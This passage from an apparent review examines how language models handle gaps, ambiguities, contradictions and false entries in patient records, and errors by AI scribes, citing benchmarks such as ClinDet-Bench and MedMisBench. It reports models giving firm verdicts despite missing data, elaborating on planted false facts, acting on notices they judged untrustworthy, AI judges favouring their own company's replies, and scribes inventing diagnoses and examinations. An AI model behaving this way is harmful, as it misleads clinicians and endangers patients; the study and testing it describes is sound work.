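A case of pancreatitis shows how a model imputes missing values. The severity score has eight items, and three points mean severe disease. The patient had no points on the four known items, and the description left out the other four, all blood values. Gemini 3 Pro identified all four omissions and calculated that the disease would be severe only if at least three of the missing values were abnormal. It treated this as unlikely because the known results were normal, and answered that the disease was not severe.

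This argument has some merit, because doctors act on probabilities all the time and the rule of determinability is strict, counting every possible value however unlikely. But the model was asked what the score showed, and the score did not yet support a conclusion. The four values come from routine blood tests, so getting them would be a small burden compared with the harm of missing a severe case.

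Some of the models' answers may also reflect a habit of medical writing. Doctors often leave out normal findings, so a reader who assumes that an unmentioned abnormality is absent will often be right. *ClinDet-Bench* treats anything unmentioned as unknown, but the researchers did not explain this in the prompts. They also did not test any clinicians. They assumed that a human would score 100%, because the task follows fixed rules, but a busy doctor might well make the same assumptions as the models.

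At least one widely used benchmark, the medical calculation test MedCalc-Bench, rewards imputation by treating any input that a note doesn't mention as absent or normal. Vera Zúñiga tested this convention on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases. In half of them, the note lacked the information needed to determine the patient's risk category. A program that treated missing inputs as normal put 91.2% of patients in the right category. Nearly all its errors were in the dangerous direction, with 8.5% of patients placed in too low a risk category. A version that kept "unknown" separate, and could ask a simulated clinician for the facts that mattered, placed only 0.1% too low.

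When a model assumes that missing values are normal, its errors don't cancel out, because the assumption makes sick patients look healthier than they are. If the missing fact is an allergy or a failing kidney, the assumption can make a dangerous drug look safe.

The eight models in *ClinDet-Bench* date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can do much better. Vera Zúñiga also tested Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in 2026, and it answered too early in only 0.2% of cases. The conditions were easier, however, because Opus 5.5 had a calculator and a list of the required inputs, and could question the simulated clinician. When that clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the rate rose to 2.7%.

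### More facts can make it worse

A model might do well on *ClinDet-Bench* without applying the rule. The researchers made the incomplete cases by removing more and more facts, so the undeterminable cases generally contained fewer facts than the determinable ones. A model that abstained whenever a description seemed to contain few facts would often be right.

*When to Stop Asking* separates the two by giving a model pairs of incomplete cases, one determinable and one not, and asking it to pick the determinable one. Because the model has to choose, its general willingness to abstain can't affect the result. In some versions of the pairs, the researchers added a relevant fact to one case without changing which case was determinable. In others, they added irrelevant text instead. There were 120 pairs in nine versions each, or 1,080 comparisons per model.

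All five models favored the case with the extra fact, a tendency the researchers call factor coverage bias. The two stroke patients show why this is a mistake. Three of the five items are known for the patient with high blood pressure and only two for the 80-year-old, but only the 80-year-old's risk is settled.

When the models answered without reasoning first, they chose wrongly in 34% to 43% of the original pairs, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Reasoning cut this to between 2% and 20%. But an extra fact in the undeterminable case raised the error rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 12.5% to 23.3%, and that of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B from 10% to 24.2%. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting did best. Its errors rose from 2 in 120 to 6 in 120, which could be due to chance.

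Irrelevant text had the opposite effect. It made the models less likely to pick the longer case as determinable when they answered without reasoning, but most of this effect disappeared with reasoning. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the bias, and removing irrelevant text from a chart wouldn't eliminate it.

If the bias also holds for whole charts, a long record could make a model more confident that it has enough information. Watanabe and colleagues did not test this. Their cases averaged 41 tokens, and they never had a model judge a single case by itself, as it would in practice. They also note that worked examples of the correct procedure improved results on *ClinDet-Bench*, so some of the bias might be easy to correct where the procedure is known.

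### Gaps in real charts

In a real chart, the model also has to discover that something is missing. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 750 cases from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston hospital data. Each of 16 AI systems had tools for searching one patient's record at a time and had to answer an audit question with "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". The systems included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than any model in *ClinDet-Bench*.

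One question was whether a patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The main sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. One reading far enough above the patient's baseline justifies a "yes". A "no" requires at least two readings, because a single normal reading might have missed the peak. If the record has only one reading and it is normal, the correct answer is "lack of data". The clinicians who wrote the criteria thus applied the idea of determinability to more than scores, but they had to work out by hand which facts each question required.

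When the correct verdict was one of the two indeterminate ones, the systems still gave a firm answer in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases. They made the opposite error, withholding a verdict that the record supported, in 7.3% to 16.5%.

In one case, the 16 systems had to decide whether the record established why a patient with cirrhosis had come in confused. The patient had stopped taking a medicine that prevents such confusion, an obvious possible cause. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, and nobody had tested it for infection, the most dangerous possible cause. Thirteen systems gave a firm verdict anyway, some with great confidence. Seven ruled out infection based on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tests that fluid.

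That chart may have been complete by Hogan and Wagner's definition, since nobody had made the missing observation. Better record-keeping would not have supplied it. A more careful model could have flagged the gap, and a doctor could then have taken the sample if the patient had still been in hospital.

Raising the reasoning effort from low to high changed accuracy here by only 0.7 percentage points, far less than in *When to Stop Asking*. Chatrath and colleagues think the difficulty is finding the right evidence rather than reasoning about it. That would explain the difference, because the short cases gave the model every available fact.

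The verdicts treated as correct in this study are less certain than those in *ClinDet-Bench*. Three AI models produced them, usually by majority vote, and two of the three were also among the models tested. In a sample of 70, clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of the 24 split verdicts. The clinicians also worked from the models' reports rather than the charts, so they could easily have overlooked evidence that all three models had missed.

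### Who judges the answer?

Free-text advice is even harder to judge, because someone has to decide whether the reply took proper account of what was missing. Researchers often leave that decision to another LLM. Afrasyab (2026) found in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* that the choice of judge can change which model looks safe.

Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Four models replied to the shortened conversations. A reply passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, and failed if it gave confident advice as though nothing were missing.

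When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, its own replies failed 14% of the time, the second-best result of the four models. When the other three models judged them, those replies failed 30% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best either way, failing 6% of the time under GPT-5.5 and 8% under judges from other companies. Some of the difference in GPT-5.5's results arose because it was a lenient judge in general. After an adjustment for this, it still favoured its own replies by about 10 percentage points, but there were so few conversations that this could be chance. The evidence that judges favour their own company's model was somewhat stronger across all four models together.

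Two independent clinicians also rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One passed 52% and the other 70%, while the four AI judges passed between 66% and 84%. The stricter clinician failed about one in four of the replies that all four AI judges passed. Failure rates based on AI judges may therefore be too low.

The deletions were crude. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened messages and found that 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered as they stood. Unlike a chart without a kidney test, a message that stops mid-word shows the model that something is missing. Afrasyab, who founded the company that paid for the study, did this check alone.

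The two clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the replies. Afrasyab suggests that they may have had different but defensible standards, with one expecting the model to ask before giving advice and the other accepting advice if the model stated what information was missing. Which approach is safer probably depends on the complaint. The model should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance before asking about their medical history, but it can usually ask someone who wants a new prescription for more information before giving advice.

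## What does a model do with an ambiguous, contradictory or false entry?

One patient in the American survey of visit notes found a note that gave the size of a gestational sac as 25 mm, although the ultrasound report gave 2.5 mm. An LLM that receives both documents has to resolve a contradiction. If the software fetches only the note, the LLM receives a false entry that looks like any other measurement. Researchers have tested these two problems with different experiments, and ambiguous entries are a third problem.

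### Ambiguous entries

Abbreviations can be ambiguous. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. In a cardiologist's letter the meaning is usually obvious, but a problem list may contain just the two letters. An LLM has to infer the meaning from the surrounding text and can get it wrong, as one did with some acronyms in Kenyan clinics.

Doctors also record suspicions. "Possible pulmonary embolism" means that someone considered a blood clot in the lung, and a summary that drops the word "possible" turns the suspicion into a diagnosis. An undated entry such as "previous GI bleed" could refer to a bleed last month or to an ulcer nine years ago. Unclear units can be even more serious, since a blood glucose of 10 is somewhat high in mmol/L, the usual British unit, but low enough to kill in mg/dL, the American one.

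Tests of noisy text often use simpler defects than ambiguous, contradictory or false entries. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) measured how typing errors, sound-alike words and missing words affected three models' performance. In 151 of 270 combinations of model, task and error, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. In 15, it fell below half its original level. Missing words reduced performance the most and typing errors the least.

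That is reassuring about spelling, but it doesn't test ambiguity, because "diabtes" has only one sensible reading. In two of the three tasks, the models judged the mood of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by disease, neither of which involves patient records. In the third task they answered questions about medical notes, and performance held up in 47 of 54 combinations, but the published example has the errors in the question, not the note.

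In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude models the unprocessed records of 25 heart patients and had them answer questions from a national registry of heart procedures. Experienced abstractors, whose job is to extract such data by hand, had sorted the questions into six categories by how much judgement each required. The models were right 96% of the time on questions about whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular event. They did much worse on some questions that needed interpretation, scoring 56% on the patient's frailty and 12% on the reason for the visit to the catheterisation lab.

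Two abstractors also answered every question independently and agreed about 98% of the time, so the charts were generally clear enough for experienced readers. This result fits poorly with Dover's view that bad records make any system unsafe, even though his own company, Carta Healthcare, ran the study.

The result doesn't refute him, though. Easy questions account for most of the 98%, and nobody recorded how often the abstractors agreed on the hard ones. Two people who read the same wrong entry can also agree on a wrong answer. Some of the models' failures may not have been reasoning errors, because the models saw only a preselected set of documents for each question, which may not have included the right one. Some of the difficulty also came from the registry's questions rather than the charts.

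### Contradictory entries

When two entries conflict, a reader can trust the newer one, the one from the more authoritative source, or the one that appears more often. The reader can also report the conflict and let someone else decide.

No rule for choosing between conflicting entries is safe in ordinary charts. The newest note may contain old information, as when a resident in Portland copied "No new imaging" from two days earlier. Discharge summaries carry authority, but in the Boston data they had the highest share of statements that the tables did not support. Choosing the most frequent entry may be the worst rule, because copying makes a single mistake appear many times.

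Reporting every conflict has a drawback too, since clinicians would have to read about one-hour differences between notes and tables. Determinability can help decide which conflicts to report. If two conflicting kidney results both rule out a drug, the decision is the same whichever is right, so the system can answer without reporting the conflict. If only one of them rules it out, the clinician needs to know about the conflict.

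When entries conflict, LLMs often rely on one of them, and not always for a good reason. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, built artificial cases in which a series of numbers and a written summary support opposite predictions. The model is given 16 readings of a risk score that drifts up or down with some random noise, and has to predict whether the next reading will be above or below 0.5. The summary describes a different series with the opposite outcome, and exactly one of the two sources is right.

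In the simplest version, both sources covered the same period and nothing marked either as better. Alibaba's Qwen3 models followed the numbers, while Llama 3 and Mistral relied more on the text. Neither choice is a mistake in itself, because the prompt gave no reason to prefer one source, but two hospitals with identical charts could get opposite answers if they use different models.

Nearly all the models were also more accurate when the correct source came last in the prompt. If that also holds for real charts, a hospital could change the advice its doctors get just by listing notes from newest to oldest instead of oldest to newest.

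Other versions included a clue. In one, timestamps showed which source was more recent, and the more recent source was always right. In another, half the numbers were missing, or a sentence warned that the observations behind the summary were incomplete or corrupted. The models used the timestamps more consistently than the signs of unreliability. Relying on dates is risky in a chart full of copied text, because old information can appear under a recent date.

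All seven models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better. The seven models also had to answer A or B, so they could not report the conflict.

The models in Matheson and colleagues' study were told to decline when they weren't confident, but they did so just 1% of the time. Questions about the timing of events were the hardest category, with 62% accuracy, though this figure is rough because the main analysis included only four such questions. The models got the patient's arrival time right in only 20% of cases. An ambulance handover, a triage note and a billing record can each give a different time, but the models declined only 4.9% of the timing questions.

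Models can mishandle contradictory sources outside medicine too. *ConflictScore* (2026), which proposes a measure of how well LLM answers reflect disagreements among their sources, cites earlier work in which models often overlooked the disagreements. Models can also respond unreliably to new evidence about a patient, according to *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026).

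### False entries

If nothing else in the prompt contradicts a false entry, the model has to use general medical knowledge to identify it as doubtful. Researchers test whether models do this by adding one false statement to an otherwise accurate case.

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six LLMs on 300 simulated cases, each with one invented laboratory test, sign or disease. One invented test was a blood test called "serum neurostatin", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. With standard settings, the LLMs elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of answers on average.

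Omar and colleagues call all these answers hallucinations, but an answer that only repeats the fake test matches the chart. The model goes beyond the chart only when it explains what the test means. A repeated falsehood would therefore pass a check of whether the output matches the record, like the one that 99.2% of the Stanford facts passed.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are not necessarily better at this. Respan's *Clinical AI Hallucination*, a vendor's article, describes a follow-up in which GPT-5 elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o.

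A model that acts on a falsehood is more dangerous than one that only repeats it. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false statement changes a model's decision. The researchers took 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five medical datasets and had an LLM write a plausible false sentence supporting each wrong option. A model answered each question first without and then with one of these sentences. In another version, the model saw a true sentence supporting the correct option and false ones supporting all the others.

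| Model | Original question | One false claim added | True and false claims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 81.3% | 53.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (medium reasoning) | 75.6% | 47.5% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning) | 83.5% | 29.9% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (medium reasoning) | 77.6% | 37.2% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 30.6% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 27.1% | 49.5% |
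| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 22.2% | 36.7% |
| Average of all 11 configurations | 71.1% | 38.0% | 70.5% |

Given a single false claim, the models changed 51.5% of their correct answers, mostly to the option the claim supported. Every model received the same questions and false claims, so the large gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from the models. A lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain the gap, because Gemini did slightly better on the original questions.

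More reasoning did not reliably help. It slightly reduced the share of correct answers that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned, but raised that share from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The models did much better when true and false claims appeared together, though they still changed 18.7% of their correct answers. The contradiction may have helped them detect that some claims were wrong, or the true claim may have given them the answer. Real charts often contain the correct fact too, as in Portland, but the software has to retrieve it.

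Some responses may have been wrongly counted as failures. Clinicians and clinical researchers checked a sample of the questions and judged that the official answer was still correct after the addition in 84.3% of cases, leaving the rest in doubt. The same panel reviewed 89 responses for harm and classed 38.2% as wrong, influenced by the false claim and potentially seriously harmful. This figure probably overstates how often a false claim leads to serious harm, because 84% of the reviewed responses were wrong, compared with 62% in the benchmark as a whole.

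### Does a clinical note make a false claim more convincing?

Omar and several of the same colleagues tested this in a larger benchmark, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, they gave 20 LLMs false claims from social media, from simulated cases and from real hospital discharge notes to which they had added one false recommendation. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this advice.

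The models accepted falsehoods in discharge notes more often than falsehoods from social media, according to Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the format, because the claims also differed. The researchers invented the recommendations in the notes, whereas the social media claims were common health myths, and a model's training data may contain many rebuttals of those. Testing the format alone would require putting the same claim in a note and in a social media post.

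Zhou and colleagues get closer to this by presenting models with false claims as plain statements, as a patient's belief or as information from an official source such as a guideline or a discharge note. The models abandoned 65.2% of their correct answers after a plain statement, 69.5% after an official one and only 18.5% after a patient's belief. When the researchers swapped these labels in a smaller set of questions, claims labelled as a patient's belief were still by far the least persuasive.

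So citing an official source did little to make a claim more persuasive, at least on average. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that in the *Lancet Digital Health* benchmark, appeals to authority did make models more likely to accept a claim, while most other rhetorical framings made them less likely to. Neither result shows that the format of a clinical note has a special effect. But plain statements were persuasive enough without an official label, and charts consist largely of them.

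A model can also be wrong to doubt a patient. The patients' claims in *MedMisBench* included many amateur diagnoses, which deserve some doubt, but the benchmark doesn't show whether a model would also dismiss a patient who correctly says the chart lists the wrong allergy.

### How much did a warning help?

Both groups tried warning the models. When Omar and colleagues added a short caution to the prompt, the rate at which models elaborated on the invented detail fell from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%.

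Zhou and colleagues warned the model more explicitly that the added context might be false or outdated, and told it to ignore anything that conflicted with the case or with accepted medical knowledge. With this warning, the share of correct answers that models abandoned after one false claim fell on a subset of 600 questions from 62.3% to 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39.0% to 28.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.5% to 57.4% for Qwen3.6-27B.

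The failures that remain after a warning that the added sentence may be false reflect worse on the model than the original ones. Exam questions normally contain only true statements, so a model could reasonably treat the added sentence as a premise only if the prompt did not include this warning.

A warning could also make a model disregard true entries. This effect was small in *MedMisBench*. With the warning, Gemini's accuracy on the original questions fell from 85.3% to 81.5%, while Claude's barely changed and Qwen's rose slightly.

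Outside medicine, a warning can have a much larger downside. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave five models false and genuine notices about matters such as payments and schedules, and asked them to act on each. With a warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash took harmful actions on 7% of the false notices, down from 29%, but it also carried out only 48% of the genuine requests, down from 89%. The clinical equivalent would be a system that ignores real allergies because some recorded allergies are false.

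Recognising a falsehood also did not reliably stop a model from acting on it. When given no warning, the models in the same study took the harmful action on 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy.

Web search helped Gemini 3.1 Pro far more than any warning did. After a false claim, the model abandoned 81.5% of its correct answers on a small set of very hard questions without search, but only 16.1% with it. Flash-Lite's rate fell less, to 40.7%.

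### Planted and natural errors

Experiments like these measure how well a model tolerates errors that a researcher has designed. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 robustness studies published up to September 2025 and found that only 11 relied on situations that could plausibly arise in clinical work. They judged 19 implausible, 15 of them for deceptive intent, meaning that the test tried to trick the model in a way no clinician would. They put Omar and colleagues' invented details in this group.

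Chang and colleagues accept that false information can come from a handover mistake or a patient's faulty memory, and would consider a test built on such errors plausible. They also think deliberate tricks can be useful for revealing a model's worst failures, but object that tests built on these tricks can't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

Planted errors probably exaggerate the danger in one respect. Zhou and colleagues chose every false claim to support a particular wrong answer, whereas many natural errors do not affect the decision. For example, if a note gets the time of last year's blood test wrong by an hour, a model can accept the wrong time without harm.

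Planted errors make the task too easy in one respect. A planted error usually stands alone in an otherwise sound case, so the rest of the case can contradict it. Natural errors tend to lead to other entries that seem to support them. For example, a false diagnosis of heart failure may lead a doctor to prescribe a diuretic and book a follow-up visit, and later notes will repeat the diagnosis. The model then reads a prescription, an appointment and several notes that all seem to confirm it.

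Most importantly, many of the planted falsehoods are about medicine rather than the patient. A model can reject "serum neurostatin" because no such test exists, and it can check an invented treatment rule by looking it up. These experiments test whether a model applies medical knowledge, and the differences between models show room for improvement. But medical knowledge does not help a model detect a plausible error about the patient. If a chart gives a patient's weight as 85 kg when it is really 58 kg, both figures are ordinary, and even a model with complete medical knowledge would calculate the wrong weight-based dose.

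## What happens when AI writes the records that AI later reads?

Until recently, false entries in patient records came mostly from people, but AI scribes now add them too. A scribe drafts a note from the conversation, and a clinician signs it into the chart. A decision support system that later reads the chart gets the signed note but not the recording, so it has to treat the scribe's mistakes as facts about the patient.

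*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a London case that came close to completing this loop. The tool, Annie, summarises documents that arrive at a general practice. A healthy man in his mid-20s had been to hospital with tonsillitis. Annie's summary listed type 2 diabetes, probable angina and several medicines with doses, and gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road in "Health City". A member of staff noticed the mistakes but accidentally saved the original version. The man then received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false diagnosis, and a nurse questioned it the next day. Nolan mentions no physical harm.

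Anyone who read the address would have known something was wrong, but a model that received only the diagnosis and the medicines would have had little evidence of an error in either.

The patient watchdog Healthwatch England began its research after other patients told its local branches that AI scribes were causing errors in their records, according to its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Healthwatch found wrong drug names and diagnoses, Stanciuc reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026). At the time, 27 different scribes were in use. These reports show that errors reach patients' records, but they don't establish how often.

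### What three scribes got wrong

The most detailed count comes from *One note in three*, the August 2026 audit that included the inaudible answer about allergies. The auditors gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations. Fifty-seven were British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and the auditors wrote the other 40. One scribe produced two notes per consultation, which brought the total to 565 notes.

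Claude Opus 5 compared each note with the transcript 12 times, usually looking for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 candidate errors. It rated 5,898 of them as important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each reviewed these separately, with instructions to reject any candidate they could defensibly refute, and a third model settled disagreements. Only 618 survived, but 177 of the notes (31.3%) contained at least one. The five largest groups were:

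| Type of error | Verified findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The note gave the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis |
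| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | A telephone note described a rash under "physical examination" |

Several searches could report the same error, so the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors. All the omitted diagnoses came from one scribe.

A later model could catch some of these errors. One note gave a temperature of 13.7°C, which is plainly wrong for a conscious patient. But nifedipine looks normal in a list of medicines, so a decision support system would check it for interactions and not the ibuprofen that the patient actually takes.

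AI scribes can also leave out facts that should limit treatment. In one consultation, the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but the note recorded a new prescription without the allergy status.

The invented examinations cause a different problem because they hide the fact that no examination took place. In the telephone consultation, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. A model that reads the note would treat the rash as already examined and would have no reason to suggest an examination.

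These three products are probably not unusual. Ontario's auditor general tested 20 AI scribes that the province had approved, according to the news report *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. All 20 were inaccurate or incomplete in at least one test. Nine invented information about the patient, and 17 missed details about mental health.

### Counting errors

The share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are left out. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in many clinics would supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. None of the consultations came from live care, where conversations are often longer and messier.

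The biggest caveat is that the result depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. The auditors had Claude Opus 5 re-review 1,295 of the candidate errors, from 115 notes, with instructions to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record. The share of candidates it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of these notes with at least one error was 27.8% under the original review by several models and 96.5% under the lenient instruction.

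The strict count may be too low. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The auditors had also mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. But clinicians may simply tend to agree when shown a possible error. The auditors also sell software for evaluating AI, so they benefit if buyers worry about how to measure error rates.

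*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in notes from 100 consultations. When an LLM judge counted everything not stated in the transcript as a hallucination, the average rate was 35.2%. When it accepted reasonable clinical inferences and could consult medical reference data, the rate was 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. The researchers, who work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, argue that the lower figure is the right one.

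That standard is fair for a draft that the doctor will read straight away, but less suitable for a chart that a model will read next year. If a patient describes burning stomach pain and the scribe writes "likely peptic ulcer disease", the inference may be reasonable, but a later reader will assume it was the doctor's opinion.

An earlier study seems to show far fewer errors. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of practice consultations. The doctors found that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained hallucinations and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

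These are rates per sentence, whereas the audit's figure is a rate per note. The 450 notes averaged 29 sentences. If every sentence had the same independent chance of containing a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%

Errors probably cluster in certain notes, which would make the true share of notes with errors lower. The two studies also counted different things, since the audit included omissions and excluded less important errors. Still, with an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, a large share of notes could contain an error.

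The study's two percentages also have different denominators, because omissions are counted against the sentences in the transcript and hallucinations against the sentences in the note. The study found about nine times as many omissions as hallucinations (1,712 and 191), but the percentages make them look only about twice as common because a transcript has many more sentences than a note. The doctors judged that 44% of the hallucinations could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

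Both rates are averages over 18 versions of the software, and some versions were much better than others. One made two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. Another, which first split the conversation into separate facts, made 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Asgari and colleagues were developing their own product, so they had an interest in showing that it could improve, but doctors did all the checking by hand.

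### What happens before the signature

A clinician's signature protects later readers only if the clinician corrects the errors before signing. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a live trial at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

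Across the 960 notes with editing data, the physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. About two-thirds of the rated drafts had no problems, so light editing doesn't mean that the physicians were careless. But they rated only the drafts, not the signed notes, so the number of errors left after editing is unknown.

Clinicians do correct some important errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits from another Californian hospital system and found that 27.3% concerned medicines and 25.9% diagnoses. One draft gave the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump", which the clinician changed to 500 mg.

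A mistake like that is easy to spot, but the review *For the record* points out that omissions are harder because the clinician has to notice something that isn't there. The review also cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Clinicians also adjust how certain a draft sounds. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the final versions. Where clinicians reworded a sentence, they made the section less certain in 3,440 cases and more certain in 2,516. The most common change was from "likely" to "possibly". This suggests that AI scribes slightly overstate certainty, although the study's word list contained far more expressions of doubt than of confidence. If a clinician does not correct an overstated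 draft, the chart will express more certainty than the clinician had.

### AI summaries and note bloat

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when a model reads a chart that already contains AI-written text. They used the notes from 300 hospital stays in MIMIC-III. These notes predate LLM scribes, so the only AI-written text was what the researchers added. A reader model received the notes from one stay and wrote the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that explains what happened to the patient. The researchers then compared this with the clinicians' version.

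The first experiment was about note bloat, the build-up of redundant text in a chart. An LLM summarized the earlier notes, and the researchers inserted these summaries among the originals until the summaries made up between 5% and 50% of the record. For comparison, the researchers inserted the same amount of either text copied from earlier notes or template text with no facts about the patient.

The copied and template text made little difference to the output, but the AI summaries made it slightly worse for all seven reader models. When inserted text made up a quarter of the record, the output's score for word overlap with the clinicians' version was 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points lower with AI summaries than with copied text. When inserted text made up half the record, an LLM judge rated the main reader's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied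 text. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest, at about half the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

The content of the summaries must have caused the effect, rather than the AI's wording, because the results barely changed when the researchers had the LLM rewrite the copied notes in its own words. Perhaps a minor finding looks more important after a summary has repeated it. With AI summaries in the record, the main reader wrote longer hospital courses that included more claims missing from the clinicians' version. The share of claims that contradicted the clinicians' version hardly changed, so many of the additions may have been true but unimportant.

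This is weak evidence of danger. The effect is small, and when AI summaries made up only a tenth of the record, the judge rated accuracy slightly higher than with the rewritten notes. The result for copied text also offers only limited reassurance, because the experiment measured the effect of adding text to a chart. It did not test the effect of copying a mistake, which was the problem in the Portland notes.

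### Diagnostic overcall

The second experiment, on diagnostic overcall, produced a larger effect. Diagnostic overcall means recording a diagnosis as an open possibility when the evidence doesn't support it and a clinician would have left it out. Liu and colleagues give the example of a patient who keeps asking whether a cancer has returned. The doctor writes that a recurrence is unlikely only because the patient keeps asking, but an AI model may treat the note as evidence that the doctor is actively considering one.

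For each hospital stay, the researchers chose a diagnosis that did not appear in the record. An LLM rephrased a passage from one note, then made a second version that also mentioned the diagnosis as possible or not yet excluded. The two records were otherwise identical. If the reader model mentioned the diagnosis only when summarising the second record, the overcall had spread.

With the main reader, Gemma 4 26B, this happened in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The difference could be due to chance. Across the five other readers, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first kind of diagnosis and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. The models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. The summaries' standard quality scores did not detectably change.

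This is partly because Liu and colleagues told the models to use only what was in the notes and to keep any expression of doubt. A model that repeated "possible pneumonia" unchanged was following instructions. The experiment shows that a summary can be faithful to the chart and still pass on a diagnosis that no doctor made, but not that models preserve doubt without such an instruction.

The two models with the highest accuracy ratings on the original records also passed on the most overcalls, and the model with the lowest rating passed on the fewest. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but one would be plausible, because a model that extracts more from a record would also extract more of its mistakes. If so, switching to a better model could make this problem worse, unless the model also checks the record for mistakes.

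A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries from the main reader without knowing which summary in each pair came from the altered record. The clinician agreed with the LLM evaluator in 22 cases about whether the diagnosis had spread. However, the clinician judged only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses to be overcalls and considered most of the others reasonable given the rest of the record. The rates of 24.6% and 16.1% therefore include some diagnoses that a doctor might well have wanted in the summary.

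Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls had spread, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers chose equal numbers of pairs with and without spread, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often overcalls spread.

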